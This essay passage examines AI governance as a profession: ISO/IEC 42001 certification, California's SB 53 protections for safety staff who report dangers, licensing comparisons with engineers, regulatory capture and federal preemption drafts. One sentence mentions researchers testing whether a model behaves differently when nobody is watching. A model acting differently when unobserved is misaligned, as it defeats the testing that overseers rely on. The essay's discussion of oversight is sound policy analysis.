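The International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members mostly manage how companies handle personal data, began certifying AI governance professionals by exam in 2024. In its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance. The survey had about 670 respondents, and people who answer a professional association's survey are more likely than average to work somewhere that takes the subject seriously. "Working on" could also mean anything from a full department to one lawyer with an extra task.

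It also has a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI through policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Since July 2025 a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the auditors.

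The certificate covers the management system and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Responsible Care's outside certification had the same weakness. An auditor would notice if nobody had reviewed the risk assessments for two years, so the certificate gives some protection against neglect. But a company could follow every step of the procedure and still release a model that most experts considered unsafe.

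Most people in this occupation also do different work from the safety staff at frontier developers. A bank's AI governance manager might check whether a lending model discriminates or whether a chatbot leaks customers' details. The researchers who test whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching, usually come from computer science or biology and don't need a governance certificate. They have more influence than governance managers over the releases that could cause a catastrophe, but there are far fewer of them, and they have hardly any professional institutions like the governance managers' associations and exams.

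The laws should create steady work for both groups. Under SB 53, somebody has to write the risk summaries, report incidents within 15 days, and review the framework every year. A new chief executive can't abolish these tasks, but the specialists who do them may spend most of their time on documents.

### Licences, public duties and the right to refuse

Structural engineers have much more power to stop an unsafe project than AI safety staff do. In many places, a large building can't go up until a licensed engineer approves the plans. The engineer owes a duty to the public as well as to the client, and can lose the licence for approving a dangerous design. A client who dismisses an engineer for refusing to approve the plans has to find another engineer, who is bound by the same rules.

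AI safety staff need no licence, so a developer can ask anyone to approve a release. No professional body can discipline a researcher who approves a dangerous model or support one who refuses. The resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that some researchers feel a strong duty to the public, but resigning leaves the release decision to those who remain.

SB 53 gives safety staff a protection that would have been familiar to equal opportunity managers in the 1970s. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

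Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

This is quite strong protection for speaking up, but only to the listed people, who don't include journalists or outside assessors. That gap could matter in a case like Tomek Korbak's. He said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI disputes his account, and other laws might protect him, but SB 53 doesn't clearly cover a safety researcher who speaks frankly to an assessor the company invited.

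SB 53 also protects disclosure but has no provision on refusing to approve a release. California's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, which would probably cover a researcher who refused to sign a false statement that the company had followed its framework. But if the company had already weakened its framework, the release might be lawful, and the employer would then be entitled to ask the researcher to approve it. A company that is free to weaken its framework can therefore also reduce the legal protection of staff who defend it.

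A licensing system would have problems too. Experts still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe, so an exam today might license people in methods that will be obsolete in a year. Developers could also fill the required posts with the licence-holders least likely to object. A narrower reform would protect anyone named in a framework as responsible for a safety judgement if they refuse in good faith to make it.

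### The case against relying on law

The most awkward objection to SB 53 is that it punishes companies for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. Each precise commitment gives a developer another way to break the law, and it is almost impossible to prove that a company has broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures", so a cautious lawyer will recommend vague wording. Companies were already writing vaguely before SB 53, but the law gives them another reason to do it. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum content, as New York's Department of Financial Services might do with its rule-making power.

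A second danger is capture, because regulators depend on the industry for information and for people who understand the technology, and may come to share its view of what is reasonable. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the California Legislature acknowledged that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. If developers all adopt the same weak test, a court might accept it, as American courts eventually accepted employers' harassment procedures.

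Outside assessors have a related problem. METR needs access to Anthropic and OpenAI to do its work, and it could lose that access after a harsh report. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against capture so far. But an assessor can become cautious without anyone asking it to, for example by choosing questions that the company is willing to discuss.

Governments can also repeal or override the laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so a federal override would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

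Members of Congress have drafted two very different replacements:

- **The House draft of June 2026** would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
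- **The Senate draft of September 2026** would also override state AI laws. But it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither had become law by early December 2026. The Senate draft shows that losing SB 53 would not necessarily leave developers with weaker duties. A federal power to block a release would be much stronger than a duty to publish a justification within 30 days, but it would also let whichever administration was in office decide. Federal policy can change, as it did for American diversity programmes, which had decades of federal support before the government began to treat some of them as illegal.

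Even after an American repeal, developers would have to follow European law to sell their models in Europe. The EU could also weaken its rules, perhaps under pressure from the United States or from European companies that find them expensive. But a developer that wanted to keep selling in Europe could stop testing its most capable models only if both governments relaxed their rules.
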